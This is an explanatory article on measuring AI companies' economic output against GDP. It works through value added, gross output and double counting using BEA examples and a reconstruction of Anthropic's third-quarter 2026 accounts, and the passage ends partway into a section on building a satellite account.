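# Measuring AI's Economic Output Against GDP

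## What GDP counts and where AI appears in it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services produced within a country in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. It is the most common measure of an economy's size. Journalists and forecasters now often compare the sales and stock market values of artificial intelligence (AI) companies with the GDP of the United States or the world. Whether such a comparison is meaningful depends on what each figure includes.

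A typical comparison uses the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two AI labs that train leading AI models and sell their use. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published in the newsletter of the research organization Epoch AI, puts their combined run rate at $105 billion in August 2026. A run rate is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. Equibles' data page *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* lists US GDP for the third quarter of 2026 at $33.01 trillion a year. The labs' combined run rate is therefore about 0.32 percent of US GDP.

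The $105 billion is the labs' sales, and they pay part of it to other companies, notably the ones that rent them computing power. Many of the labs' customers are also businesses, which recover what they spend on AI through their own prices. GDP avoids counting the same dollar at each company it passes through, so dividing the labs' sales by GDP does not give their share of the American economy. GDP covers what "labor and property located in the United States" produce, in the definition on FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* page, whereas a lab's revenue may include answers computed in a data center abroad.

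### Sales, inputs and value added

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the national accounts, the statistics used to calculate US GDP. Gross output is its term for the total value of what a firm or industry produces. For most industries this is roughly sales, but for retailers and wholesalers it is sales minus the cost of the goods they resell. Intermediate inputs are the goods and services, domestic or foreign, that a producer buys from others and uses up in production. Value added is gross output minus intermediate inputs, and it represents the contribution of the producer's own labor and capital. GDP is the sum of value added across all industries.

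BEA illustrates the terms with a small kayak manufacturer. The firm buys fiberglass, rubber and aluminum, pays for energy, and employs one person to deliver the boats. Revenue from the kayaks is its gross output, and the materials and energy are intermediate inputs. Subtracting these inputs from gross output leaves value added, which covers the employee's pay, taxes and profit. Wages are therefore part of value added, even though the firm would record them as a cost. Likewise, an AI lab's value added includes its researchers' salaries but not the electricity bill for its offices.

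Sales and value added can also grow at quite different rates. In the second quarter of 2026, real gross output in the United States grew at an annual rate of 5.0 percent and real GDP at 2.2 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). An AI company's sales should therefore be compared with gross output, which is the same kind of measure. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), makes this comparison and finds that firms producing AI models now account for "a noticeable fraction of software industry gross output", a more modest claim than a percentage of GDP.

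Where a purchase of AI appears in GDP also depends on whether it is a final good or service, meaning one that the buyer does not use up in making something else during the period. Households' purchases are final. So is investment, which in national accounting means spending on assets that help production for more than a year, such as factories, servers, software, and research and development (R&D). Buying a company's shares does not count as investment because the shares only change hands, and the only thing produced is the broker's service.

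### Three routes to one total

Statisticians can reach GDP from three directions. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, a BEA working paper, set out all three before applying them to AI. The production approach works industry by industry and then adds up the results:

Value added = gross output − intermediate inputs

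The expenditure approach follows the money of final buyers:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Imports come off because the other terms include spending on things made abroad, which is a large correction when the purchase is AI hardware. The income approach adds up what production pays out:

GDP = compensation of employees + taxes on production and imports, less subsidies + net operating surplus + consumption of fixed capital

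Net operating surplus is, loosely, profit before interest and income tax. Consumption of fixed capital is the wear and aging of buildings, machines and software. Together the two make up gross operating surplus, which the BEA paper uses in its examples. In principle the three totals are identical, and a transaction that seems to be missing from one is usually included in another entry.

### AI software built for sale

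In the paper's first example, a telecommunications company orders an AI customer service application from a computer systems design company for $100, including installation. The design company spends $20 on inputs from other industries, such as rent, electricity and repairs.

The design company's gross output is $100 and its value added is $80. The suppliers sell $20 of inputs and, in this simplified world, buy nothing themselves, so their value added is $20. The production approach thus gives a GDP of $100. On the expenditure side there is a single entry, $100 of private investment in software by the telecommunications company. On the income side, employees in all the industries receive $60 ($50 of it at the design company), and gross operating surplus is $40. (The paper's text at one point gives the design company's output as $120. Its table shows $100; the $120 is the output of all industries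 together.)

Measuring AI by adding the sales of everyone involved gives that $120, which overstates GDP by the $20 of inputs. Using only the AI company's revenue gives $100, which matches the value of the final product but credits the company with the value of the electricity and the rent.

### AI software built in house

Next, the telecommunications company makes the application itself, using its existing resources and no new inputs. It does $50 of R&D to develop the AI, then builds $50 of software around it. BEA records both as own-account investment, even though nothing is sold, because the company now owns new assets. The company's gross output and value added both rise by $100, and the matching income appears as gross operating surplus.

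Without a sale there is no market price, so statisticians need another basis for the $100. Under the updated international standard for national accounts, they value AI that a firm makes for its own use at its production cost and purchased AI at its market price, according to Strassner's slides for the International Monetary Fund, *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. An in-house system that saves its owner ten times its cost would therefore count as investment at cost. Any further gain could reach GDP only later, through the owner's output or profits.

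A bank or retailer that builds its own AI tools adds to GDP without adding to any AI company's sales, so comparisons based on revenue leave out this contribution.

### A $25 code generator inside $100 of software

The third example is closest to how businesses buy AI from the labs. A computer systems design company pays an AI provider $25 to use a code generator, writes a custom program with it, and sells the program to a third party for $100.

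The AI provider's gross output is $25. It has no inputs in the paper's example, so its value added is also $25, made up of $20 in pay and $5 in gross operating surplus. The design company's gross output is $100. Subtracting the $25 it spends on the code generator leaves $75 of value added, made up of $55 in pay and $20 in gross operating surplus. GDP is $25 + $75 = $100. The expenditure approach also gives $100, all of it the customer's investment in custom software. The $25 is not listed separately because the $100 already includes it. Adding the AI provider's revenue to the price of the program gives $125, which is the two companies' combined gross output, not GDP.

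The figures for all three cases, in dollars, come from the tables of Highfill and colleagues.

| | Built for sale | Built in house | Code generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of the AI producer | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Value added of the AI producer | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| Gross output, all industries | 120 | 100 | 125 |
| Intermediate inputs, all industries | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Compensation of employees | 60 | 0 | 75 |
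| Gross operating surplus | 40 | 100 | 25 |
| GDP | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GDP is $100 in every column, but the AI producer's sales range from $0 to $100. The ratio of AI revenue to GDP would be 100 percent, zero and 25 percent.

Small changes to the third example show that AI revenue and GDP can rise by different amounts. Suppose the design company used to write the same program without the generator, paid its staff $25 more for the extra work, and charged the same $100, so its value added was $100. When it adopts the tool, AI revenue rises from zero to $25, but GDP from this program doesn't change because $25 of value added has moved from one firm to another. What the freed staff do next may well raise GDP, but that is a separate effect. Now suppose instead that the tool lets the same staff finish two programs in the time of one, and both sell for $100. GDP then rises by $100, four times what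 the AI provider earned.

The BEA paper cautions that valuing the AI in the finished program at $25 ignores any productivity the design company gained from using it. That gain should appear in the company's operating surplus, where statisticians cannot separate it from the rest. The paper leaves these second-order effects of adoption out of all three examples.

The length of the license also affects measured GDP. The paper assumes that the $25 license covers three months, which makes it an intermediate input. If the company had bought a license lasting several years, statisticians could have recorded the payment as investment. Expenditure would then include $100 for the program and $25 for the license, so GDP for the period would be $125, even though the software and the AI provider's revenue would be the same.

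### Who buys the AI

An AI service can therefore enter the accounts in different places depending on the customer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) treat a personal ChatGPT subscription as household consumption, which adds to GDP directly. When a company subscribes for its employees, the payment is an intermediate input and counts in final expenditure only through the price of the company's own products. In their other business example, a car manufacturer's production line depends on AI running in a data center, and the car buyer pays for that AI in the price of the car.

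Several kinds of purchases that resemble business inputs still count as final. If the Department of Defense runs its models on Microsoft's cloud, the spending is government consumption. If a foreign firm rents Google's computing from a data center in the United States, that is an American export, even though the firm uses it as an input. When OpenAI trains a new model on Amazon's cloud, the spending counts as investment in intellectual property, provided that OpenAI records it as R&D.

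It is unknown how AI sales divide between final buyers and businesses that use AI as an input. Carpinelli and colleagues found no data on the split and assumed that a large share goes to final users, since companies outside the AI industry had only begun to adopt the technology. That assumption is weakened by the same paper's statement that corporations typically buy direct access to models, one of the labs' two main products, to build software or automate their work, because such purchases are mostly intermediate. Exports and R&D, however, raise the share that counts as final. Estimates of AI's direct addition to final demand therefore depend on the split they assume.

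### Prices and periods

The BEA examples are in current dollars, also called nominal values. Real values remove changes in price using a price index called a deflator. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reported growth of 6.2 percent in current-dollar GDP and 4.3 percent in real GDP. Company revenue is nominal, so its share of GDP should be calculated using nominal GDP.

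BEA's *Charting the Economy* (2026), like the agency's other publications, states quarterly growth at an annual rate, as if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. The dollar level of quarterly GDP is also annualized, so it is about four times what the country produced in those three months. Companies, however, report only the quarter's actual revenue. Euronews' *Anthropic revenue jumps 46% ahead of $2 trillion IPO bid* (2026) gave Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, which is $67.2 billion at an annual rate. That is equivalent to 0.20 percent of the annualized GDP figure of $33.01 trillion. Using the $16.8 billion without annualizing it gives 0.05 percent, which is too low by a factor of four.

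The growth rates also can't be compared directly, because Anthropic's 46 percent was nominal growth over a single quarter, while the 4.3 percent for GDP was real and annualized. In nominal terms over a single quarter, US GDP grew by about 1.5 percent.

The GDP estimate in the denominator is also less precise than it looks. BEA's second estimate raised third-quarter growth in current-dollar GDP from 5.6 to 6.2 percent, which adds roughly $45 billion to the annual figure. That is somewhat more than OpenAI's run rate of just over $40 billion. The revision hardly changes the labs' 0.32 percent, but it shows how small the numerator still is.

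### Flows and stocks

GDP and revenue are flows, measured per quarter or per year. A company's market value is a stock, measured at a single moment, as is the number of AI chips installed in the country's data centers. Dividing a stock by a flow gives a length of time. Anthropic hoped to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Euronews, which is about 6 percent of annual US GDP, or what the American economy produces in about 22 days. That percentage is not Anthropic's share of the economy, because the valuation is what investors would pay now for all the company's future profits. It was about 30 times the company's annualized sales.

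Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern rack with 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of the building, power and cooling. Cloud companies quote between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent out an equivalent rack. The deployment cost is the value of an asset, while the rental price is the value of the services it supplies in a year. The purchase counts as investment only in the period when it takes place, but the computing the rack supplies is new output each year, as a final service or as an input to something else. A count of installed chips therefore measures the capacity to produce, and only the chips added in a year should be compared with that year's GDP.

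Two figures in the same units are not necessarily comparable. In August 2026 Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market exceeded $30 trillion. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026) compared that figure with the GDP of the United States (about the same), China (smaller) and the world (about four times as large). A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would earn if it captured all of the market it defines. Like GDP, it is a flow, but it measures hypothetical sales, and sales are gross output.

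### No line for AI

These conversions are needed because the US accounts have no line item that identifies AI's economic impact (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*). BEA's detailed tables contain thousands of product categories, including three for powered circular saw blades for woodworking, but none covers AI alone. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) confirmed that this was still the case in April 2026. The value of AI software is counted within software, and AI chips share their categories with other chips.

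The official classification has no AI industry because the production of AI and AI services is spread across sectors, according to BEA director Arora (2026). Company accounts do not provide the missing figures, because many of the largest producers, such as Google and Microsoft, do not report AI separately from their other lines of business. The updated international standard provides for AI as a subcategory of computer software, but that would leave out the chips and data centers.

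BEA economists have proposed a satellite account, which would regroup existing data around AI as the agency already does for tourism. In June 2026, BEA (2026) announced that it would release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year. It described these as early estimates that would cover activities including data center construction, algorithm development and energy use.

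## From a company's revenue to its value added

A satellite account would describe AI as a whole, but an analyst can estimate a single lab's contribution to GDP from the company's own accounts. Most published comparisons stop at revenue. For instance, You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market and compare it with the size of the world economy, but leave the exact relation between AI revenue and GDP outside their article's scope. To get from revenue to value added, the analyst has to check what the revenue figure covers, subtract what the lab bought from others, add the research it did for its own use, and assign the result to a country.

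### Run rate and recognized revenue

According to You and Bye, Anthropic's run rate had reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, which implies sales of about $5.4 billion a month. Company accounts instead report recognized revenue, which is revenue from services delivered during the period, regardless of when the customer pays. A year's subscription paid for in January adds one twelfth of its price to recognized revenue each month. National accountants also record production when it takes place, so recognized revenue is the better starting point.

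A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its revenue for the year. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives recognized revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion, about half the July run rate. Revenue for the calendar year would reach $65 billion only if the fourth quarter brought in $31.8 billion, nearly twice as much as the third. A run rate can still be a fair measure of the current pace if it is compared with annualized GDP.

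A run rate also assumes that monthly revenue will stay at its latest level. That assumption is safer for subscriptions than for usage-based sales. Claude's customers have been moving toward usage-based payment, as the analyst Rolfes explains in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

### Sales through cloud platforms

Many businesses use a lab's models through a cloud platform such as Amazon's Bedrock. They pay the platform, which keeps a share. *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how the two largest labs record these sales. Anthropic records the customer's full payment as revenue and Amazon's share as a cost. OpenAI records only its share of Microsoft's sales as revenue.

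Suppose a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $25. A lab that reports gross records $100 in revenue and a $25 cost, while a lab that reports net records $75 in revenue and no cost. Gross reporting makes revenue a third higher for the same sale, but value added, before subtracting any other purchases, is $75 under both methods.

The choice of method depends on whether the lab is the principal in the sale, meaning it provides the service to the customer, or only an agent. Before Anthropic's accounts became public, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* named this classification as a likely focus for regulators and investors. The labs' combined run rate of $105 billion includes the platforms' share of Anthropic's sales but not of OpenAI's, so the 0.32 percent of US GDP calculated from it mixes two definitions of revenue.

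### From operating income to value added

Most of a lab's purchases are intermediate inputs, including rented computing power, the cloud platforms' share of sales, and data labeling by outside firms. A server the lab buys is an investment instead. Companies spread its cost over several years as depreciation, which is not subtracted in calculating value added.

A lab also produces something that it does not sell during the period, namely its next model. Company accounts generally deduct the cost of this research at once, as an expense. In the national accounts it is own-account investment, so the lab's gross output is its sales plus the value of the research. The formula for value added follows from three lines:

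Operating income = sales − purchased inputs − employee pay − depreciation

Gross output = sales + research spending recorded as investment

Value added = gross output − purchased inputs

Rearranging the first line gives sales minus purchased inputs as operating income plus pay plus depreciation. Substituting this into the other two gives:

Value added = operating income + employee pay + depreciation + research spending recorded as investment

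Any taxes on production that the company deducted as a cost would also be added back. The last term covers only research that the company deducted as an expense. If the company recorded some development costs as an asset, its operating income is already higher by that amount, and adding those costs back would count them twice.

### A lab with revenue of 100

A hypothetical lab has revenue of 100. It spends 40 on inference compute (the computing power used to answer customers' requests), 60 on training compute and 10 on other purchases. It pays its researchers 30 and its other staff 10. It owns no equipment, so it has no depreciation.

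| | Company accounts | National accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Research recorded as investment | 0 | 90 |
| Inference compute | −40 | −40 |
| Training compute | −60 | −60 |
| Other purchases | −10 | −10 |
| Research pay | −30 | not subtracted |
| Other pay | −10 | not subtracted |
| Result | operating loss of 50 | value added of 80 |

Statisticians value the research at its cost of 90, which is 30 of pay plus 60 of training compute. The formula gives −50 + 40 + 0 + 90 = 80, the same result as the table.

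This sum includes research pay in both the pay of 40 and the research of 90, but this is not double counting. Adding the 40 reverses a deduction the company made in calculating its operating loss, while the 90 is the value of a product missing from its sales. On the income side of GDP, employees receive 40 and the company's gross operating surplus is also 40, even though it reports a loss of 50.

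Training compute has no effect on the lab's value added, since it raises gross output and intermediate inputs by the same amount. For a lab that owns no equipment, the formula therefore reduces to:

Value added = sales − purchases for purposes other than research + research pay

In the example, the lab's value added is 100 − 50 + 30 = 80. If the lab doubled its spending on training compute to 120, its loss would grow to 110, but its value added would still be 80. The additional 60 would count toward GDP as the value added of the cloud company and its suppliers, in whichever countries they produce.

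How the lab classifies its computing matters much more. If it relabeled 10 of its inference compute as research, value added would rise to 90 even though the lab did nothing differently. The line between inference and research is not always clear, as when a lab runs a model both to serve customers and to generate data for training the next one.

The value added of 80 also depends on the research producing an asset that lasts more than a year. If the lab's models were useless within months and nothing from them carried over to later ones, the 90 of research would not count as investment, and value added would be −10. Much of what a lab learns from one model helps with the next, so treating all of the research as short-lived would be too severe. But even if statisticians count the 90 as investment, GDP does not subtract the value that old models lose. If this year's research only replaced models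 worth 90 that had become obsolete, the lab's value added after subtracting that loss would again be −10.

Published figures for OpenAI suggest that a lab's value added can be positive or negative depending on how its research is treated. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites financial statements for 2025 that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. They show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Those payments exceeded OpenAI's revenue, so subtracting all purchases from sales would give negative value added. Recording the research as investment raises value added by the researchers' pay and whatever part of the Microsoft payments went into developing models.

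### Research, stock pay and one-off charges in the official accounts

The research term in the formula matches the way Highfill and colleagues record AI that a company develops in house. BEA gets the amounts mainly from three annual National Science Foundation surveys of R&D spending, not from companies' published accounts. The NSF has identified AI-related R&D separately since 2019. A lab's survey answers may not match the research line in its income statement, so an estimate based on public accounts may differ from BEA's figure.

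Labs pay their employees partly in shares. The international standard for national accounts counts shares and options given to employees as compensation, and company accounts deduct them as an expense, but the timing can differ. American wage statistics draw heavily on payroll records, where stock pay generally appears when employees exercise their options or receive their shares. This may be years after the company began to record the cost. For most staff, the difference in timing only moves income between pay and operating surplus, leaving value added unchanged. Researchers' stock pay can also affect the value of own-account research, which is based on cost.

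Many technology companies publish an "adjusted" profit that does not deduct stock pay. An analyst who starts with this figure should add back only the pay that the company deducted, since adding total compensation would count stock pay twice.

The formula starts from operating income because net income includes gains and losses unrelated to production. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, according to the Associated Press, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment related to its financing. National accountants exclude such changes in the value of financial instruments from GDP. If the calculation started from the net loss without reversing this adjustment, Anthropic would appear to have negative value added three times the size of its sales.

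### Which country's GDP

Where a lab produces its services matters when comparing its output with one country's GDP, but not with world GDP. The customer's location does not matter in either case. India is Claude's second-largest market, Sahoo reports, and Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026. Services that Anthropic produces in the United States for Indian customers count toward American GDP as exports, while the work of the staff in Bengaluru counts toward Indian GDP.

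When a lab rents data centers, their location doesn't change the lab's own value added, because it subtracts the rent as an intermediate input whether the servers are in Ohio or Ireland. But if the servers are in Ireland, the data center operator's value added would count toward Irish GDP, making US GDP smaller than it would have been with American servers.

Ownership of the models is harder to assign to a country. A company can transfer its intellectual property to a foreign subsidiary, and the subsidiary's country may then record the income from it. Irish GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved such assets to Ireland. A lab's worldwide accounts do not show how much of its value added belongs to each country, and the location of its headquarters is only a rough guide.

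### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

Anthropic published its unaudited third-quarter figures in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on November 2, ahead of its stock market listing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $16,956 million, slightly more than the $16.8 billion in earlier reports. At an annual rate, revenue was $67.8 billion, or 0.21 percent of US GDP. A ratio based on value added should replace this naive one.

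Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion, which produced the operating loss of $567 million. Two of these expenses are known from the filing: $5.0 billion for compute under short-term commitments, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity.

The donation charges should go back into value added. National accountants would treat a gift to charity as a transfer out of income the company had already generated, because the gift is not a purchase of something the company uses up in production. If they treated it as an employee benefit instead, it would count as pay, which is also part of value added.

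The adjusted operating margin, which excludes both stock pay and the donation charges, provides a way to estimate stock pay. Nolan gives this margin as 15 percent, or about $2.5 billion of adjusted operating profit. That is $3.1 billion better than the operating loss, and subtracting the $2.0 billion of donations leaves about $1.1 billion of stock pay. Because the margin is rounded, the estimate could be off by about $0.1 billion.

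Anthropic's worldwide value added is thus at least its adjusted profit of $2.5 billion. Wages paid in cash, depreciation and research recorded as investment would all add to it. At an annual rate, the minimum is about $10 billion, or 0.03 percent of US GDP.

A closer estimate of value added requires a breakdown of the remaining expenses. Nolan's report contains no figures for cash wages, depreciation or researchers' pay, and does not separate training from inference compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, which was equal to 55 percent of revenue. Some of that may be depreciation, which would make value added higher than an estimate that treats it all as purchases.

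The table below shows how value added changes with the share of compute used for training, which is the only assumption that varies between rows. It assumes that compute was again 55 percent of revenue, or $9.3 billion, and that Anthropic rented all of it. Subtracting compute, stock pay and donations leaves about $5.1 billion of expenses. For illustration, the table treats half of this as cash wages and half as other purchases unrelated to research, and assumes that half of all pay went to researchers.

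| Training share of compute | Research recorded as investment, $ billion | Value added, $ billion | Value added as share of revenue | Annualized value added as share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.2 | 9.3 | 55% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 6.5 | 11.6 | 68% | 0.14% |
| 75% | 8.8 | 13.9 | 82% | 0.17% |

The last column treats all of the value added as American, so its figures are too high in every row. If half of the compute is used for training, the naive ratio of 0.21 percent is about one and a half times the value-added ratio. More than half of the value added in that row is research that Anthropic did for itself. Leaving out the research would reduce value added to $5.1 billion in every row, or 0.06 percent of GDP at an annual rate.

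Research could also make value added exceed revenue, if Anthropic paid its researchers more than it spent on inference and other purchases unrelated to research. With computing bills of this size, though, a lab's revenue will usually be larger than its value added.

Anthropic's operating income fell from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third, but its value added probably did not fall. The donation charges alone were larger than the fall in operating income. Adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, and revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

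According to the filing, compute under short-term commitments also costs significantly more than compute under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. When Anthropic pays more for inference, value added moves from Anthropic to its suppliers. Replacing the short-term commitments with cheaper contracts would move some of it back, even if Anthropic sold the same service. Sahoo writes that Anthropic rents nearly all its hardware. If it bought servers instead, part of its rental bill would become depreciation, which counts toward its own value added.

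The calculation also excludes the $895.4 billion in spending commitments in Anthropic's filing, because a commitment becomes an intermediate input or an investment only when the supplier delivers. The commitments are mostly for compute and infrastructure and equal 2.7 percent of annual US GDP. Rijo describes the spending as stretching over the next two decades, and Associated Press puts the amount due within 12 months at $70 billion.

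### Companies bigger than countries

The confusion between sales and value added predates the AI industry. *Top 200* (Anderson and Cavanagh 2000), a report for the Institute for Policy Studies, ranked companies by sales and countries by GDP in a single list, and found that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations.

*How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?* (De Grauwe and Camerman, 2002) repeated the comparison using the companies' value added. The number of corporations in the top 100 fell to 37, most of them in the lower half. The correction is especially large for carmakers and retailers, whose revenue includes the value of parts or merchandise that other companies produced.

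Even the corrected list has a flaw, because a company's value added is already part of the GDP of the countries where it operates. Adding Anthropic's value added to US GDP would therefore count some output twice. Value added can still show whether one company produces as much as a given country.

Anderson and Cavanagh's main concern was corporate power, and value added doesn't measure power either. It doesn't capture the considerable influence a company with large purchases can have over its suppliers, or a government's power to tax and make laws. Someone interested in the resources each controls could compare a company's revenue with a government's, since both are money they collect and can spend.

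The choice of measure would change Anthropic's place in such a ranking. Its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion would put it above a country with a GDP of $60 billion, but its annualized value added, between $37 billion and $56 billion in the three scenarios above, would put it below. Using value added instead of revenue lowers the figure less for Anthropic than for a company that mostly resells other firms' products, because a lab's research adds to its output.

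### Market value and GDP

More recent comparisons often use a company's market value instead of its sales. When the chipmaker Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025, news reports compared it with the GDP of countries such as Japan and India. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts Nvidia's value at $3.6 trillion in November 2026. The $1.4 trillion loss did not reduce any country's GDP by that amount, because changes in share prices are not production.

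Anthropic's first day of trading, November 19, 2026, illustrates the same point over a shorter period. The company was worth $1.5 trillion at its offering price, $2.01 trillion shortly before noon and about $1.75 trillion at the close. The morning's increase was more than seven times its annualized revenue. The $81 billion Anthropic raised by selling shares can add to GDP only when the company spends it on newly produced goods and services.

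Market value has no exact equivalent in GDP, but it can be turned into a yearly flow with an assumption about the return that investors require. In the simplest case, a company earns the same profit every year forever:

Market value = yearly profit ÷ required return

A market value of $1.75 trillion corresponds to a steady profit of $87.5 billion a year at a required return of 5 percent, or $140 billion at 8 percent. These profits are 0.27 and 0.42 percent of US GDP, whereas dividing the market value by GDP gives 5.3 percent. Even the smaller profit is greater than Anthropic's current annualized revenue. Profit excludes employees' pay, so the value added of a company that earned this much would be higher.

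The same conversion also works in the other direction. A country with a GDP of $1.75 trillion produces that much every year. If its GDP stayed constant, all its future output would be worth $35 trillion today at a 5 percent return, or 20 times the value of Anthropic.

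## Adding up the AI sector without double counting

Much of what AI companies spend is revenue for other AI companies, so adding up revenues across the sector counts some of the same money two or three times.

Suppose a household pays an application company $100 for a year's use of an AI writing tool. The application company pays an AI lab $60 to use its model, the lab pays a cloud provider $30 for computing, and the cloud provider pays a power company $5 for electricity. In the same year, the cloud provider buys $20 of new chips from a chip maker. For simplicity, assume the application company, lab, cloud provider and power company buy nothing else.

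| | Sales | Inputs used up | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Cloud provider | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| AI lab | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Application company | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Four AI companies | 210 | 95 | 115 |

GDP is $120, made up of $100 of household consumption and $20 of investment in chips. The four AI companies produce $115 of that and the power company produces the other $5. The AI companies' combined sales of $210 are almost twice their value added.

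The chips need care. The cloud provider doesn't use them up within the year, so the chip maker's $20 does not duplicate anything in the household's $100. An analyst who subtracts every payment between AI companies gets $100 and loses the investment. (If the chip maker were abroad, the subtraction for imports would take the $20 out of domestic GDP.)

Chips sold to a server maker are different because they are an intermediate input, built into a product that the server maker sells. The overlap between the two companies' revenue can be very large. Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, finds that Dell, HPE and similar hardware companies have about $73 billion of AI revenue, but about nine tenths of it is already counted in the chip makers' sales. Subtracting the chips leaves about $7.25 billion to add to the sector total.

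Summed revenue also depends on how many companies share the work. If the lab in the example bought the cloud provider, the $30 sale between them would disappear and the total would fall to $180, but value added would stay at $115. A single company that did all four jobs would report sales of $100.

### Removing duplicate revenue

The research group Exponential View has tried to remove this duplication from the figures for generative AI. According to Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, it built financial models of more than 1,000 firms and traced the payments between them. The example given is the coding tool Cursor, and the chain above uses the same proportions. When a customer pays Cursor $100, roughly $60 goes to Anthropic or OpenAI, and roughly $30 of that goes to a company that hosts the computing. Adding the three revenues gives $190. Exponential View instead assigns $40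 to the application, $30 to the lab and $30 to the host, which adds up to the $100 the customer paid.

This method gives an industry-wide run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026, the figure You and Bye cite. Revenue over the preceding 12 months was lower, at $110 billion, because sales were growing quickly.

The deduplicated total corresponds to the household's $100 in the chain, so it differs from both the AI companies' sales and their value added. It includes the electricity that AI companies buy from outside the sector. It leaves out new chips and the research that labs do for their own use, both of which GDP includes as investment. These omissions are large. DeLong reports in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* that customers paid $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, while Nvidia alone received $81.6 billion for its chips.

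Of the $30 billion, DeLong attributes $2.5 billion to application companies, $5 billion to model developers and $22.5 billion, or 75 percent, to data center operators. Business Engineer, describing the same research, puts the data centers' share in the same quarter at 82 percent. Both figures are far above the 30 percent in the Cursor example. One likely reason is that many businesses rent computing to run models themselves and pay no application company or lab.

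The $5 billion for model developers is also surprising at first, since OpenAI paid Microsoft more in 2025 than it earned in revenue. The estimate probably deducts the computing behind current sales but not the computing for training. That is reasonable for dividing up customers' payments, but it means the $5 billion is not the labs' value added.

Business Engineer reports that generative AI revenue equals 0.42 percent of US GDP, against 9.4 percent for the IT sector. With GDP at $33.01 trillion, the published AI figure lies between the 12-month total, at 0.33 percent, and the June run rate, at 0.53 percent. All three percentages compare payments by customers around the world with production in one country. If the IT sector's 9.4 percent is a share of value added, as an industry's share of GDP normally is, the comparison with IT also sets revenue against value added.

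### Where the AI sector ends

After removing duplicates, analysts must still decide which products belong in the total. Dubach compares widely cited estimates of AI revenue or spending for 2025, which range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. The low figure, from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, covers what American businesses spent on generative AI. The high one, from the research company Gartner, includes the full price of products with an AI feature. Dubach concludes that none of the estimates is wrong, which is fair as long as nobody treats them as measures of the same thing. Much of the difference between Menlo's $37 billion and Exponential View's $175 billion comes from adding consumers and the rest of the world, so reading the two figures as a trend would make the industry appear to have grown almost fivefold.

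In the four-company chain, counting only chips gives value added of $20, counting only models gives $30, and counting all four companies gives $115. The widest definition, which counts every product that contains AI, would include things that have little to do with AI. If a $1,000 laptop comes with an AI assistant, its price also covers the screen, the battery and the keyboard. Ideally the total would include only what the assistant adds to the price, but that is hard to measure because stores rarely sell the same laptop without it.

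Highfill and colleagues collected four official definitions of AI, which don't agree on the boundary either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines AI as "software and/or hardware" that can learn to solve complex problems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI system by its ability to infer from inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The OECD's definition would cover a shop's recommendation engine, which Exponential View's total for generative AI leaves out.

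Another option is to define the AI sector as a set of companies. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) identified more than 5,800 AI companies, with revenue of £23.9 billion and gross value added of £11.8 billion, or 49 percent of revenue. Because both figures cover the same companies, the study provides a rare direct measurement of the gap between revenue and value added. The ratio would not apply to the American labs, which spend unusually large amounts on computing and research.

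### How to build a satellite account

A satellite account has to define what it covers before it can produce any numbers. Highfill and colleagues describe a three-step process that starts with the supply and use tables, which record what each industry produces, who buys it, and what the industry uses up in production.

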